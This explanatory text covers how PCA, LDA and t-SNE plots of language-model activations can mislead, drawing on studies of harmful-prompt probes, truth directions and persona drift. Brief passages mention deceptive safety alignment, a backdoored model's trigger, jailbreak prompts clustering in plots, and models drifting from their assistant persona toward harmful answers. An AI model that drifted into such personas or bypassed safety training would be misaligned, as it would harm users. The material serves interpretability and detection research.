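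A joint fit gives every group some influence over the axes. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, used one to study models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They recorded the last layer's activations for 300 harmless and 300 harmful prompts, both just before the reasoning and just before the answer. For the second recording, they inserted the marker that starts the answer, so the model skipped its reasoning. They scaled the columns to equal variance and fitted a single PCA to all four groups. The table gives the distance in the plot between the centres of the harmless and harmful groups.

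| Model | Before reasoning | Before answer |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 18.6 | 49.6 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 8.5 | 59.1 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 15.2 | 64.1 |

The two columns within a row can be compared because the groups share axes. In R1-Qwen-14B, for instance, the centres were about seven times as far apart before the answer. But each model had its own PCA, so the table doesn't show that GPT-oss-20B separates the prompts better than R1-Llama-8B. After scaling, the total variance equals the length of the activation vector, so distances also tend to be larger in models with longer vectors.

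Even within one model, a joint fit favours the largest differences. The plane may therefore have captured the gap between harmless and harmful prompts before the answer but missed part of the gap before the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also compared the full vectors using cosine similarity, and again found that the two kinds of prompt differed more before the answer, so the choice of plane is unlikely to explain the whole result.

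Group sizes affect a joint fit, as the trigger prompts show, so it is sensible to use the same number of activations from each group. Fitting PCA separately to each group avoids this problem and shows each group along its own directions of greatest variance, but the resulting plots have different axes.

### Why separately fitted components don't line up

If a researcher fits separate PCAs to layers 10 and 11, a cluster may move from the top left of one plot to the bottom right of the other only because both axes changed sign, since the sign of a component is arbitrary. Sign changes are easy to undo when the component vectors share a space. *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p>1 million* (2014) compares components across resampled versions of a dataset, and first flips their signs where needed to best match the original components.

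Components with similar eigenvalues are a harder problem, because they can rotate into each other. Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, drew 25 samples from a perfectly round two-dimensional cloud and ran PCA on each. The components pointed in all directions, since the cloud has the same variance in every direction.

They also worked out how close two neighbouring eigenvalues must be before treating them as equal is simpler. The threshold is a difference of 21% of the larger eigenvalue for 1,000 samples, and their formula gives about 46% for 100 samples and 14% for 3,000. All but one of the standard datasets they tested had at least one pair below the threshold. The formula assumes normally distributed data, and those datasets had at least ten times as many samples as dimensions. Activation tables often have more dimensions than samples, so the thresholds are probably too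 low for them.

How much this matters for a plot depends on which eigenvalues are close. If the first two are nearly equal and the third is much smaller, the picture may rotate, but the distances between its points hardly change. If the second and third are nearly equal, the plotted plane can tilt, and a cluster visible in one plot may be missing from the next. *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) describes the Davis–Kahan theorem, by which the error in the first k components is inversely proportional to the gap λₖ − λₖ₊₁, so the relevant gap for a two-dimensional plot is λ₂ − λ₃.

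*Determining number of factors under stability considerations* (2024) proposes splitting the data in half, running PCA on each half, and finding the largest angle between the two resulting planes. If the sine of that angle is close to 0, the plane is reproducible. If it is close to 1, at least one of the plotted directions is probably noise.

Components from different models can't be compared directly, because the models' activation spaces have unrelated axes and may have different numbers of dimensions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead compared how each model arranges the same 275 characters, such as a pirate or a consultant. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play each character, then averaged the activations over each character's responses to get one vector per character. They ran PCA separately on each model's vectors and measured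 how closely each character's vector aligned with each component.

For the first component, these alignments correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. For the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was only 0.56, and both were almost unrelated to Gemma's. Plots of the third component would therefore show different things for different models, even though the axis has the same label.

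### Why new points can land too close to the centre

A small fitting set also distorts the positions of new points. When there are more dimensions than samples, PCA can tilt its components to fit random variation in the vectors it was fitted on, which pushes those vectors outwards in the plot. The random variation in new vectors doesn't match this tilt, so they land closer to the centre.

Lee, Zou and Wright (2010), in *Convergence and prediction of principal component scores in high-dimensional settings*, demonstrated this with 100 simulated samples of 5,000 dimensions, drawn from three groups. They fitted PCA and projected 100 new samples from the same three groups. By their estimate, the new samples' coordinates shrank to 47% of the expected size on the first component and 33% on the second. Their formula for the shrinkage is

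(λ − 1) / (λ − 1 + γ)

Here γ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples, and λ is the true variance along the component divided by the variance in a noise direction. For 4,096-dimensional activations and a component with λ = 20, the factor is 0.58 with 300 samples and 0.93 with 3,000.

Some directions are too weak for PCA to find. If λ is below 1 + √γ, the fitted component is almost at right angles to the true one. The threshold is 4.7 with 300 samples and 2.2 with 3,000. These formulas assume that all the noise directions have equal variance. Real activations usually vary along far fewer directions, so the effects are probably milder.

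Shrinkage could easily mislead someone who adds new prompts to an old plot. If the horizontal axis runs from harmless to harmful, the new prompts would look less extreme than the old ones, even if they came from the same source. Lee and colleagues correct for this by dividing the new coordinates by the estimated shrinkage factor. It is simpler to keep some of the original prompts out of the fitting set and project them along with the new ones. Shrinkage affects both groups equally, so it can't explain any difference between them.

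### Axes chosen using labels

PCA ignores labels, so it can miss a difference between classes if other differences are larger. A supervised axis uses the labels to look for that difference directly. The simplest is the difference between the class means:

w = μ₁ − μ₂

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also accounts for the spread within each class:

w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

S is the average within-class covariance matrix. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which members of the same class differ widely. Once either axis has been computed, new vectors can be projected onto it, as with a PCA component.

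The danger is that a supervised axis can find a separation that doesn't exist. Suppose we have 3,000 activation vectors of 4,096 numbers and label each one by tossing a coin. To put every "heads" vector at exactly 1 and every "tails" vector at exactly −1, we need an axis w and an offset b with

wᵀxᵢ + b = ±1

for every vector. This gives 3,000 equations in 4,097 unknowns, which almost always have a solution. The plot would show a perfect gap between two groups that differ only in the result of a coin toss.

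The difference between class means is less flexible but has the same problem. Each vector contributes to its own class's mean, which tilts the axis slightly towards separating it from the other class. If the variance were equal in all d dimensions, n randomly labelled vectors would form two groups about 2√(d/n) standard deviations apart along this axis, or 7.4 standard deviations for 300 vectors of 4,096 numbers. New vectors with random labels would have an expected gap of zero on the same axis.

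*So you think you can PLS-DA?* (Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a supervised relative of PCA that looks for directions correlated with the labels. The researchers gave random labels to random points and increased the number of dimensions relative to the number of points. Once there were at least twice as many dimensions as points, the method separated the two groups perfectly, but its cross-validation error on held-out points stayed between 48% and 53%, no better than guessing.

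Running PCA on group averages also uses labels, because someone has to assign the groups, and it can show false differences between them. *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics* gives an example using body-shape measurements of 100 males and 100 females, with the females split at random into two groups. The two female groups overlapped completely in an ordinary PCA plot but separated slightly when PCA was fitted to the three group means. *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis* found that such false differences shrink as the groups get larger. Lu and colleagues' character averages are therefore less prone to this problem when they include many responses. The team generated 1,200 responses for each character but kept characters with as few as ten that passed their filter.

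In *Microsaccade Inspired Probing*, Melo, Abreu and Pasareanu (2025) disturbed the signal that gives a model each token's position and measured how much this changed the pattern of each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. They plotted these changes, rather than raw activations, with both PCA and LDA. In the PCA plots for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompts from one method of bypassing safety training formed a clearly separate cluster. True and false statements were harder to tell apart, and toxic comments hardly separated from ordinary ones.

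The LDA plots have sharper margins, which Melo and colleagues take as evidence that the classes are linearly separable. But Melo and colleagues don't say whether the plots show held-out texts. With hundreds of features and as few as 1,000 texts in a dataset, LDA would make even randomly labelled groups look partly separate in a plot of the texts it was fitted on.

Their classifier provides better evidence because they tested it on held-out texts. On one set of toxic comments, it reached an AUROC of 0.91, so the features contained information about toxicity that the PCA plot barely showed. But the classifier was a small neural network, so this result doesn't establish that a straight line could separate the classes.

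### Following conversations along a fixed axis

Lu and colleagues' study is a good example of reusing an axis. In all three models, the first component of the character averages had figures such as bards and ghosts at one end and roles such as evaluators and consultants at the other. The model's default persona, the helpful assistant, was close to the evaluators and consultants.

For most of their monitoring, they replaced this component with the Assistant Axis, which is the difference between the default persona's average activation and the average activation of the characters the model had fully adopted. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in every model. They recommend the difference between means because the first component may not have the same meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the default persona was not at either end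 of it.

They then projected new conversations onto the axis. Another AI model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. The models mostly stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Projections onto the first component drifted similarly. Because these conversations weren't used to choose the axis, the kind of overfitting that separates random labels can't explain the pattern.

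Position on the axis was also somewhat related to behaviour. Lu and colleagues had the models play a character in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The further a model was from the assistant end after the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). But the axis leaves out important differences, such as the one between angels and demons. Both were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon prompts led to more harmful answers.

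A researcher can use a fixed axis to compare turn 3 with turn 12, or one conversation with another, as long as the model and layer stay the same. The axis would not reveal a change in some other direction.

### Distance from the plane as a warning

Components that describe the fitting set well may describe new data badly. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, to explain 70% of the variance among the character averages. The components of this character space explained only 19% to 34% of the variance among 18,777 responses to ordinary chat prompts, so most of the variation lay outside the space. This is to be expected, since individual responses also differ in topic and wording.

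For a single vector x, the part that the plot leaves out is the residual, its distance from the PCA plane:

r = √(‖x − μ‖² − ‖z‖²)

Here z is the vector's position on the plot. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the new vector stood out because it was the only one off the plane. With real activations, two components usually leave a large residual for every vector, so a researcher needs to know what size is normal. Held-out vectors of the same kind as the fitting set give a fairer range than the fitting set itself, because PCA fits its components to make the fitting set's residuals small.

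This check also works better with more components than the plot uses. Suppose ordinary vectors have residuals of about 100 when PCA keeps two components, and a new input differs from them by 20 units in an unfamiliar direction. Its residual is √(100² + 20²), or about 102, which is unlikely to stand out. If keeping 50 components reduces the ordinary residual to 20, the same input has a residual of about 28, which is much easier to notice.

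This check might have helped with the backdoored model. When the fitting set contained only 10 triggered prompts, much of the trigger's effect must have been along directions missing from the plot, so it would have increased the residuals. Whether the increase would have been noticeable depends on how much the residuals of ordinary prompts vary.

A large residual indicates that an input is unlike the fitting set, but not how it differs. An unusual input can also have a small residual. For example, a vector ten times as far from the mean as any other has a residual of zero if it lies exactly along the first component. It would still be easy to spot on the plot, unless the fixed axis limits cut it off.

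## Does a gap between clusters in the plot mean a gap in the model?

In an unscaled PCA plot, two groups that are 3 units apart are at least 3 units apart in the original activations. A gap in a t-SNE map gives no such minimum. There are proofs that t-SNE will separate clearly distinct clusters, but it can also draw a wide gap between groups that barely differ, and it can break up data that has no groups.

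### When t-SNE is certain to show clusters

The main guarantees concern early exaggeration, the opening phase of a run, when the program multiplies all the affinities by a factor α. In *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that each cluster then shrinks exponentially fast towards a small ball. They assume that every pair of points in a cluster has at least a minimum affinity, that all points start close together, and that α times the step size suits the number of points n, ideally about n/10. The ball's size depends on the cluster's affinity with outside points. If that affinity is high, the ball may be as wide as the whole map, and the result then doesn't show that the cluster ends up compact.

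Two clusters could still shrink onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely from a random start but did not rule it out. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, did so by also tracking the centre of each cluster. By their definition, a map fully shows the clusters if any two points in a cluster are at most half as far from each other as they are from any point outside it. They prove that t-SNE achieves this with a probability of at least 99% under the following conditions, where b is a typical squared distance within a cluster and γ is a positive number:

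- Within a cluster, no squared distance is below b/(1 + γ), and every point has at least 51% of the cluster within a squared distance of b.
- Between two clusters, every squared distance is at least 1 + γ log n times the larger of their two b values.
- No cluster has fewer than a tenth of the average number of points, and the number of clusters k is much smaller than the fifth root of n.

These conditions are hard to meet. With 3,000 activation vectors, the theorem covers a few clusters at best, because the fifth root of 3,000 is about 5. It also requires α to be well above k²√n log n and well below n. For two clusters and 3,000 vectors, those limits are about 1,750 and 3,000, but common software uses an α of 12.

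Li and Mossel point out that other theoretical work on t-SNE has the same mismatch, and that these proofs describe the map at the end of early exaggeration, not the finished map. This may not matter much when the clusters are clear. When Linderman and Steinerberger mapped 10,000 images of handwritten digits with an α of about n/10, the early phase did nearly all the clustering, and the later steps only rearranged the result.

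The theorem requires only a small gap between clusters. For round Gaussian clusters with variance 1 in each of d dimensions, the centres need to be about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In 4,096 dimensions that is 8 units, although each vector is about 64 units from its own cluster's centre and 91 from the other vectors in that cluster. In an example from Arora and colleagues, t-SNE separated ten Gaussian clusters whose centres were half a radius apart, while a PCA plot merged them.

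Early exaggeration closely resembles spectral clustering, an older method that finds clusters using the eigenvectors of a matrix of neighbour relations. Li and Mossel credit the formal proof of this connection to a 2022 paper by Cai and Ma. According to *Large data limits and scaling laws for tSNE* (2024), a spectral layout can therefore replace early exaggeration if the data are strongly clustered. Linderman and Steinerberger warned that, because the methods are so similar, finding the same clusters with both is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated methods.

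t-SNE can also separate clusters well while misrepresenting the arrangement of points within each one. Li and Mossel considered points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, with a thin band around the equator removed, leaving two caps. If all the bandwidths are equal, the map with the lowest possible loss puts nearly all the points in a tiny ball. Yet the results of Arora and colleagues suggest that t-SNE should separate the caps. Li and Mossel's experiments mainly support the view that both happen. The map is tiny, but zooming in reveals two clusters, and within each, most points have close neighbours that were not close on the sphere. Plotting software zooms in automatically, so a reader would see only the two clusters.

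### Gaps in data that has no groups

All these proofs assume that the data is clustered, so they don't show that a clustered map must come from clustered data. Linderman and Steinerberger argue that the data has at least as many clusters as the map has separate ones, but only for data already known to be clustered.

Haridas and Murray give two simple counterexamples. They spread 2,000 points along a straight line in three dimensions and ran t-SNE with a perplexity of 5. The line broke into many pieces, and the breaks were in different places when t-SNE started from random positions than when it started from PCA. They also mapped a square grid of 400 points nine times from random starts, with a perplexity of 4. Two of the maps split the grid into two well-separated pieces, and all nine had smaller splits. PCA would have reproduced both the line and the grid exactly.

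Many false gaps in t-SNE plots come from low perplexity. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Distill, 2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson sampled 500 points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the map seemed to contain dramatic clusters. At 30, it was a round cloud with almost evenly spaced points. They consider the even spacing a strength of t-SNE, because points from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie close to a sphere, at roughly equal distances from each other.

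They also ran t-SNE on points along a knotted loop, five times at each of two perplexities. At a perplexity of 2, three of the five maps had false breaks in the loop. At 50, all five maps looked the same apart from rotations and reflections. A gap that appears only at low perplexity, or in only some runs, is therefore probably an artefact.

In other simulations, Wattenberg and colleagues confirmed that t-SNE draws clusters of very different widths at about the same size. They also tested whether the distances between clusters are meaningful, using three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50 the map showed the arrangement well, but at lower values the clusters looked equidistant. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried worked well. Initialising t-SNE with PCA might have helped in this case, because two components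 are enough to represent the positions of three cluster centres.

A difference in spread can also produce a separate clump in the map, even when the data has no gap. Arora and colleagues studied two Gaussian clusters with the same centre, one between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other. They proved that t-SNE with early exaggeration makes almost all of the tighter cluster visible. Wattenberg and colleagues ran a similar simulation with two groups of 75 points in 50 dimensions, one 50 times as tight as the other. At a perplexity of 30, the map correctly placed the tight group inside the wide one but greatly exaggerated its size. At a perplexity of 50, the outer group turned into a ring.

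If half the prompts follow one template and the rest vary freely, the activations for the template prompts may form a tight bunch in the middle of a wide cloud. t-SNE could show them as a distinct cluster even if the two groups have the same average activation.

### Why barely separated data can give a perfect map

Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves a t-SNE map unchanged, and Bergam and colleagues traced t-SNE's exaggeration of clusters to this property. The earlier vector had three neighbours at squared distances 1, 4 and 9. Adding 10 to each gives 11, 14 and 19. The extra 10 multiplies the top and bottom of the affinity formula by the same factor, which cancels, so at a perplexity of 2 the affinities are still 0.73, 0.24 and 0.04. But the farthest neighbour was originally three times as far away as the nearest, and now it is only √19/√11, or about 1.3, times as far.

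We can construct vectors with these distances by giving each original vector a new dimension of its own, where its entry is √5 and every other vector's entry is 0. Any two vectors then differ by √5 in two of the new dimensions, which adds 5 + 5 = 10 to their squared distance.

To measure how strongly data are clustered, Bergam and colleagues use the silhouette score. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

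s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of the dataset is the average over all points. It ranges from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means that the clusters are tight and far apart, 0 means that the other cluster is as close as the point's own, and a negative score means that it is closer.

Suppose points in the same cluster are a distance of 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. The table shows the effect of adding a constant to all the squared distances.

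| Added to squared distances | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 4.36 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 10.44 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 31.64 | 31.76 | 0.004 |

All four datasets give exactly the same t-SNE maps. More generally, Bergam and colleagues prove that any dataset with a positive silhouette score has an "impostor" whose score is any chosen fraction of the original, and that both have the same set of possible maps at every perplexity. In particular, a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

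They built such an impostor for measurements of 2,638 blood cells. Its clusters were much weaker than those in the original data, but its map was almost indistinguishable from the original map. Each cell still had the same neighbours in the same order, so the impostor had the same groups as the original, and its map was misleading only about how far apart they were.

When all the distances are nearly equal, very small differences determine the whole map. Bergam and colleagues changed the distances between 200 equidistant points by 1% or less, and t-SNE produced very different maps depending on the changes. They prove that datasets this close to equidistant can produce every map t-SNE can produce. If PCA is applied before t-SNE, the invariance is no longer exact, but in their tests on two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar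 maps.

A PCA plot can also show a clean gap between two groups when all the points are nearly the same distance apart. Suppose 3,000 vectors form two clusters of 1,500, with every vector in a cluster at the same point and the two points 10 units apart. The first component explains 100% of the variance. Now add 1,000 to the squared distance between every pair of vectors. This adds the same small amount of variance to each of the 2,999 possible components, so the first component keeps its direction and the plot still shows two groups about 10 units apart. But vectors in the same group are now 31.6 units apart, and those in different groups are 33.2 apart. PCA gives the reader two clues that t-SNE doesn't. The axis still shows the gap correctly as 10 units, and the explained variance falls to about 5%, which shows that the plot leaves out most of the variation.

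### How one point can hide two clusters

t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that are there. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. They then added a single "poison point" at the mean of the 400, and the clusters disappeared from the map. The PCA plot kept its two clusters. A point at the mean leaves the mean unchanged and reduces the variance in every direction by the same factor, 400/401, so the components do not move.

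This happens because points in a high-dimensional cluster are closer to its centre than to each other, even though almost none lie near the centre. If each point has 2,000 entries with variance 1, two members of a cluster are typically about 63 units apart (√4,000), but each is only about 45 units from the centre (√2,000). So a point at the mean of the dataset is the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, unless the two clusters are very far apart.

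As a rough calculation, suppose the perplexity is 30 and a point's affinity is split between the poison point and 399 others, which share their part equally. The poison point must then take about 55% of the affinity. The program reaches this balance by widening the bell curve, which makes members of the point's own cluster stand out much less from members of the other cluster. Most of the attraction in the map then pulls towards the poison point, and little of the rest helps keep the two clusters apart.

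At a perplexity of 1, the poison point receives all of the affinity. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in this case, a dataset with a silhouette score of 0 and one with a score of 0.42 can have exactly the same t-SNE loss once each contains a poison point. In simulations with more ordinary settings, a single poison point still had a similar effect on a dataset of 5,000. A single poison point affected UMAP less, but several could change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

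They also tested 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, using vectors of 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. They added 220 poison points, about 10% of the dataset. To link articles on different topics, they made each point by blending ten random articles with one of two centres found by k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of placing it at the overall mean. The silhouette score of the articles in the t-SNE map, measured with their true topics, fell by about half. Averages of many vectors lie close to the middle of the data, so such points add little variance and should have only a small effect on a PCA plot.

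These results are compatible with the finding by Liu, Ma and Zhong, from their work on the leave-one-out map, that deleting one point barely moves the others, because they deleted ordinary points and the poison point is close to the worst case. An ordinary point is usually a near neighbour of only a small part of the dataset, so hardly any could act as a poison point. In the 2,000-dimensional example, almost every point is within 2 or 3 units of the typical distance of 45 from its cluster's centre, so none is near the middle.

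Researchers could create a poison point by accident, for example by adding the average activation of all the prompts to a t-SNE run as a landmark. It is safer to leave averages out of the run and mark them on the finished map, for instance at the middle of each group's points. Counting how many vectors share the same nearest neighbour would reveal most poison points before the run.

### Why outliers end up next to a cluster

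A point far from all the others hardly disturbs a t-SNE map, but it is also hard to see there. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty space between it and the other points by the diameter of those other points, or by 1 if that diameter is smaller. A vector 1,000 diameters away from the rest scores 1,000. They prove that, for a large dataset, no point can score more than about 3.27 in a stationary t-SNE map, meaning one where the gradient is zero. In their experiments, the score in the map was seldom above 0.2.

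The limit arises because even the most isolated vector has some affinity with the others, and attraction weakens more slowly than repulsion as distance grows. A distant outlier therefore moves back toward the other points until the two forces balance.

One of their examples uses financial data on 5,050 users, 50 of whom had committed fraud. All 50 were outliers in the original 30 dimensions. The PCA plot kept most of them apart from the other users, but the t-SNE map mixed them in. A researcher looking for unusual prompts in a t-SNE map of activations could miss them in the same way. UMAP also hides outliers, and tends to put them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE more often leaves them at the edge.

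t-SNE's handling of outliers is an advantage if the aim is to see the clusters. Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 far outliers to the BBC articles, about half as many as there were articles, and the topic clusters remained intact. With PCA, outliers can take over the axes. In a test with two Gaussian clusters and up to 100 outliers, the outliers dominated the PCA plot, much as the very long activation vectors at the first position of a text do.

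### The dispute over whether the maps are useful

Chari and Pachter argued in 2023 that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable tools for exploring data. According to Bergam and colleagues, Chari and Pachter used single-cell data to show that the maps distort distances heavily and often misrepresent neighbourhoods and clusters. They also compared the maps to art. Some critics want researchers to stop using the maps altogether. Lause, Berens and Kobak defended them in 2024, stressing that they are useful in practice.

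In their review, De Bodt and colleagues, including Kobak, support careful use of these maps. They note that clustering algorithms also depend on subjective choices and arguably distort the data more, since they typically force every point into one group, yet they attract less criticism. In the review's comparison on four datasets, t-SNE kept neighbours together best, while PCA and multidimensional scaling preserved distances best. Critics who measure distances and defenders who measure neighbours can therefore both be right, because some of their disagreement is about what a map should preserve.

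According to the same review, neighbour embeddings can exaggerate gaps in real data. When these embeddings are used to map human genomes, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one population's cluster instead of between the two. A PCA plot of the same genomes placed Central and South Americans, who often have mixed ancestry, between the populations they descend from. In plots of 20,300 cells from developing brain tissue, t-SNE and UMAP emphasised separate clusters and did not show the continuous development that other methods revealed.

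t-SNE can also miss clusters without any poison points. Yang, Chen and Corander reported in 2021 that it failed on several real datasets with clear clusters. Haridas and Murray note that changing the perplexity or the optimisation algorithm did not solve the problem. The datasets did not meet the conditions set by Arora and colleagues, so this doesn't contradict the theorem. It does suggest that real data may often fall outside it.

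The best argument for t-SNE relies on the same invariance that lets it exaggerate clusters. Suppose activation vectors contain independent noise with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. The noise adds about 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 to every squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 181. Methods that try to preserve distances have to represent the 8,192, which makes all the points look almost equally far apart. t-SNE is unaffected by a constant added to every squared distance, so only the random variation of about 181 can obscure the clusters. A shift between two groups starts to stand out when its square is comparable to 181, or at about 13 units. This also explains the small gap between clusters in the theorem of Arora and colleagues. In d dimensions, the random variation grows with √d, so the shift needed grows with d^(1/4).

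Bergam and colleagues accept that the invariance may help filter out noise. They mapped two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, and the maps looked much the same even though the distances between data points became more alike as the number of dimensions grew.

A weak separation by ordinary distance can still be important to a model. Suppose the average activations of two groups of prompts differ by 20 units, with the same noise as before. Vectors in the same group are typically 90.5 units apart, and vectors in different groups are 92.7 apart. The silhouette score is only about 0.02, so by that measure the wide gap in a t-SNE map would greatly exaggerate the separation. But along the line between the two averages, the groups are 20 standard deviations apart, so a later layer or a linear probe that reads this direction could tell them apart almost without error. The map alone doesn't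 show whether the groups are also far apart by ordinary distance, and neither the map nor the silhouette score shows whether the model uses the difference.

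## What have these plots shown inside language models, and did the readings hold?

Most of the patterns in plots of language model activations are real, but the first interpretation has often been too broad. A gap between harmful and harmless prompts can come largely from how the prompts are worded. Moving an activation around a circle of weekdays changes a model's answer, but at least one model doesn't do its calendar arithmetic on the circle. Researchers corrected both interpretations by experimenting on the full activation vectors.

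### Harmful and harmless prompts

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, plotted the first two principal components of Llama2-7B-Chat's activations for contrasting sets of prompts. The sets separated in the plots, whether they differed in safety, truthfulness or emotion. Teo and colleagues take two distinct clusters as a sign that the model represents the concept along a direction.

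They tested this reading most fully for emotion. In four models of different sizes, they compared prompts about events like a message from a crush with prompts about events like a friend failing to turn up. The two groups overlapped at layer 3 in every model. At the last layer, they separated in the models with more than 3,000 numbers per activation vector but not in the smaller ones. Linear probes tested on emotions missing from their own training data were also more accurate in wider models. This makes the reading for emotion more credible, but it doesn't show that width is the cause, because wider models also tend to have more parameters and more training data.

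The reading for harm did worse in a similar test. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) recorded the last token's activations at the last layer of seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained a classifier to separate harmless prompts in the Alpaca dataset from harmful prompts in either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested it on datasets not used in training. The table gives the range of accuracy across models and training sets.

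| Test prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training datasets | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly (harmless, new dataset) | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful, new dataset) | 0–30.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful, new dataset) | 0.4–43.4% |

These classifiers did worse than chance on the harmful prompts, since guessing would get about half of them right. One possible reason is that ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A classifier that had partly learned to tell questions from instructions would classify harmful instructions as harmless.

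Two further tests suggest that the gap in the plot reflects wording and structure more than harm. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on held-out prompts from the training datasets, so separating harmful prompts from harmless ones there doesn't require much understanding. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the original prompts still labelled 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts harmful. In PCA plots of three models, the cleaned prompts clustered with the harmful ones, while prompts from other datasets formed their own clusters.

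The cleaned prompts are an imperfect control. GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding substitutes, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so a model might read some of the cleaned prompts as misspelt harmful requests. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, the classifiers labelled 83% to 100% of them harmless. Wang and colleagues see this as proof that the classifiers had relied on the original phrasing. But the classifiers also labelled most unfamiliar harmful prompts harmless, so they may label any unfamiliar prompt that way.

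Despite these failures, the models could evidently tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts and 99.8% of the harmless ones. But a gap between two datasets was poor evidence of this ability.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) used separate probes for different kinds of harm. When applied to the residual stream, these probes typically had low accuracy on HarmBench. After the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations, newly trained probes were still highly accurate, so a direction that separates harmful prompts may not be the only one.

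*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers learned a harm direction for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its cosine similarity with each prompt's activation. For harmful prompts, the similarity was near zero up to about layer 8, then rose steadily to 0.4 or more in the late layers. For harmless prompts, it stayed near zero on average. The same pattern appeared in three other model families. It also persisted when the prompts were paraphrased, which is evidence that the direction does not depend only on exact wording. Cleaned prompts would be a harder test, because they keep the structure of a harmful prompt and change only what it asks for.

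### True and false answers

The t-SNE plots in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* show activations for 400 answers, about half of them true, to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose wrong answers resemble plausible human errors. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the study plotted the activation at the last token of each answer in layer 14, with a t-SNE perplexity of 30. True and false answers formed distinct clusters, and the best linear probe, at layer 13, had an AUROC of 0.914 on held-out answers. The study concludes from a similar plot for Qwen2.5-7B that the classes have a "genuine geometric separation" and that the probe's success is not an artefact of the classifier.

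The plot adds little to the probe's result. t-SNE can't overfit the labels because it doesn't use them, but testing the probe on held-out answers already guards against overfitting. The width of a gap in a t-SNE map is also not a reliable measure of how well the classes separate. The probe classified 82.5% of the held-out Llama answers correctly, so it got about one in six wrong, which a reader couldn't easily infer from a description of two distinct clusters.

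The study has better evidence that the classes are geometrically separated. For each layer, it divides the distance between the centres of the two classes by the spread within them, using the full vectors. This ratio rises through the early layers and levels off around the depth where the probes work best. The study also includes PCA plots in which the classes separate.

Each test of the probe used only 80 answers, and the reported score is the best across all layers, which may make it slightly too high. The study also supplied the answers instead of letting the model write them, so it tested whether activations differ between true and false statements that the model reads. The result may not carry over to the model's own hallucinations.

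It is also unclear what the probe detects. Each probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, and the study lists transfer between datasets as a next step. The classifiers for harmful prompts scored about 99% under similar conditions and then failed on new data. Surface differences may matter here too. On HaluEval, another of the study's benchmarks, a single measure of how widely the last token spreads its attention in Llama's first block had an AUROC of 0.941. The study attributes this to attention concentrating on relevant evidence when an answer is well supported. But attention can also spread more widely in a longer text, so a difference in length between true and false answers could contribute.

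Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested this kind of transfer in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate true statements from false ones, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, which means that they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones.

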